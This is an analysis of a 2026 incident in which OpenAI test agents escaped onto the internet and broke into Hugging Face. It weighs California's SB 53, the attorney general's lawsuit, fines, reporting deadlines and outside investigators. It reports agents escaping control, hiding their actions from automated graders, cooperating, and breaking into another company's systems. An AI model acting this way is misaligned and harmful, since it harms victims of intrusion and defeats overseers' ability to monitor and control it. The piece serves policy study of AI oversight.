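SB 53 had been in force for more than six months when the agents attacked. The law requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. But a senior official at the office told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported.

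This is because the law's definition covers loss of control over a model, or theft of a model, only if it causes death or injury. It covers other harm only if a catastrophic risk has materialized. Breaking into another company and copying its data fits none of these categories.

A fourth category, which might have applied, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. METR found agents disguising their actions, which seems close to that description. However, OpenAI says that the deception was aimed at automated graders and that there was little sign of attempts to fool human reviewers. The category also excludes tests designed to bring out such behavior. A developer deciding for itself whether to report could easily have argued that it didn't need to.

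The same law requires the emergency office to collect confidential summaries of developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. OpenAI's summary could have mentioned agents escaping onto the internet in May, but the public can't tell whether it did.

Officials began to press OpenAI publicly after its announcement. In their August 3 letter, the 15 attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records and asked it to stop tests that push models toward advanced hacking until it showed that it could run them safely. The letter was much like a Chinese administrative interview. OpenAI had already disabled the test in question two weeks earlier.

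California had not signed the letter. Bonta announced a formal investigation in September, and the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the demand for documents that followed on September 30. He sued on November 16, about four months after the break-in.

Because SB 53 did not fit the case, the suit relies on older, more general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. It argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that OpenAI misled the public about its precautions. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) also reports an accusation that OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation by answering its subpoenas with little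 more than blog posts, public information and redacted messages.

The state is asking for:

- court orders to end the alleged unlawful practices and the alleged danger to the public
- civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI entities it is suing
- repayment of any money or property OpenAI obtained improperly
- any profits from the alleged violations

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the civil penalties would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000. The court could reach a far higher total by counting every customer OpenAI misled. For a company this size, the court orders and the claim on its profits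 are probably a larger threat than the penalties.

OpenAI disputes that it was careless. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, and said it had worked constructively with Bonta's office.

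OpenAI is right that the problem extends beyond its own agents. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. But that is a weak defense against the charge of ignoring warnings, because a company that knows its whole industry struggles to contain agents has more reason to stop when its own escape.

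The complaint and METR's report also give nearly opposite accounts of OpenAI's openness. METR's investigators received more than a thousand unedited transcripts and called the company very forthcoming, while the attorney general says it stonewalled. Both may be accurate, since OpenAI chose to invite METR and could edit what it published, while anything it gave Bonta could become evidence against it. A regulator that both investigates accidents and punishes companies for them should expect companies to tell it less about the next accident.

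### Would a fine have stopped the tests?

In July 2026 OpenAI had little reason to fear a fine under any of the five AI laws. The EU's power to fine developers of general-purpose models began on August 2, three weeks after the break-in. The EU's Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it probably would not have covered the research model anyway. South Korea was not imposing fines, New York's law had not taken effect, and the Texas law is mainly about intentional harm. California's law allowed penalties if OpenAI broke its published safety plan, but not for the break-in itself.

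A larger and more certain fine for an escape might still have changed some of OpenAI's decisions. The agents' behavior surprised the company, but it chose to leave research tests outside its monitoring, to let the test continue in June and to restart two days after a serious compromise.

SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is too small to get a company's attention. It is only two and a half times the cost of the computing that METR used in its brief investigation. A fine based on revenue, like the EU's, would get more attention, but only if it covered models that a company is still testing.

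A cure period would not have helped here, even if an official had learned of the first escape on May 26 and served notice that day. The 60 days that Texas allows would have given OpenAI until July 25 to correct the problem, two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The only warning that might have prevented the attack was an order to stop the tests immediately.

### Would a reporting duty have been quick enough?

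Arnold and Llerena, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, argue that the incident shows the need for stronger duties to share information. How much a report would have helped depends on when the reporting period starts and how long it lasts. The table compares California's 15-day limit with the 72 hours in New York's law, assuming that a reporting duty covered each warning sign and that OpenAI recognized each sign the day it appeared. Agents entered Hugging Face's systems on July 11.

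| Warning sign | Report due within 15 days | Report due within 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| May 26: agents reach the internet | June 10 | May 29 |
| June 27: alert about agents probing the network | July 12 | June 30 |
| July 5: agents found in control of an internal service | July 20 | July 8 |

Under the 15-day rule, only a report about the first escape would have arrived before the break-in. Under the 72-hour rule, all three reports would have arrived in time, but officials would have had just three days after the last one to understand it and persuade OpenAI to stop. The Office of Emergency Services would have needed experts ready to do that.

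The assumption that OpenAI recognized each sign is generous. The team that saw agents on the internet in May apparently did not treat it as an emergency, and in early July the leaders of incident response did not understand what the messages meant. People can't report a danger they haven't recognized. A duty to report any unauthorized internet access, however minor it seems, would avoid that problem, but officials would also receive many reports about harmless events.

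OpenAI's announcement of its role in the attack is weak evidence that voluntary disclosure makes a new duty unnecessary. OpenAI made the announcement the day after establishing its role, without a law requiring it to. But Hugging Face had already published news of the attack and held evidence that pointed to OpenAI, so OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent. Incidents that no victim had announced are a better test. If Xinhua's figures are right, OpenAI had made public at most a third of its losses of control.

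### Would outsiders have noticed sooner?

Outside investigators would probably have helped most in June, when the evidence was already in OpenAI's records but staff thought it showed a technical nuisance. METR's team needed only days to see how the agents were cooperating, but it already knew that something serious had happened and where to look. An outsider checking tens of thousands of ordinary agents would have had a harder job. METR also had to leave much of its reading to AI tools, which it says are often unreliable.

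An outsider also needs the power to get a test stopped. If METR had been there by invitation in June and raised the alarm, the same staff who let the test continue could have overruled it. The Decoder reports that METR now wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation. That would help companies learn from past escapes, but on its own it would not stop one in progress.

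On paper, the EU has the strongest power to inspect AI models, since the Commission can demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. But EU law exempts research before release, which weakens this power, and China's Interim Measures have the same gap.

OpenAI itself has asked California to close this gap. In a post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it proposed requiring developers to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. If lawmakers read "could" broadly, the duty would cover agents that have only escaped onto the internet, as OpenAI's had by May 26, but a narrow reading might limit it to agents that have started attacking another company.
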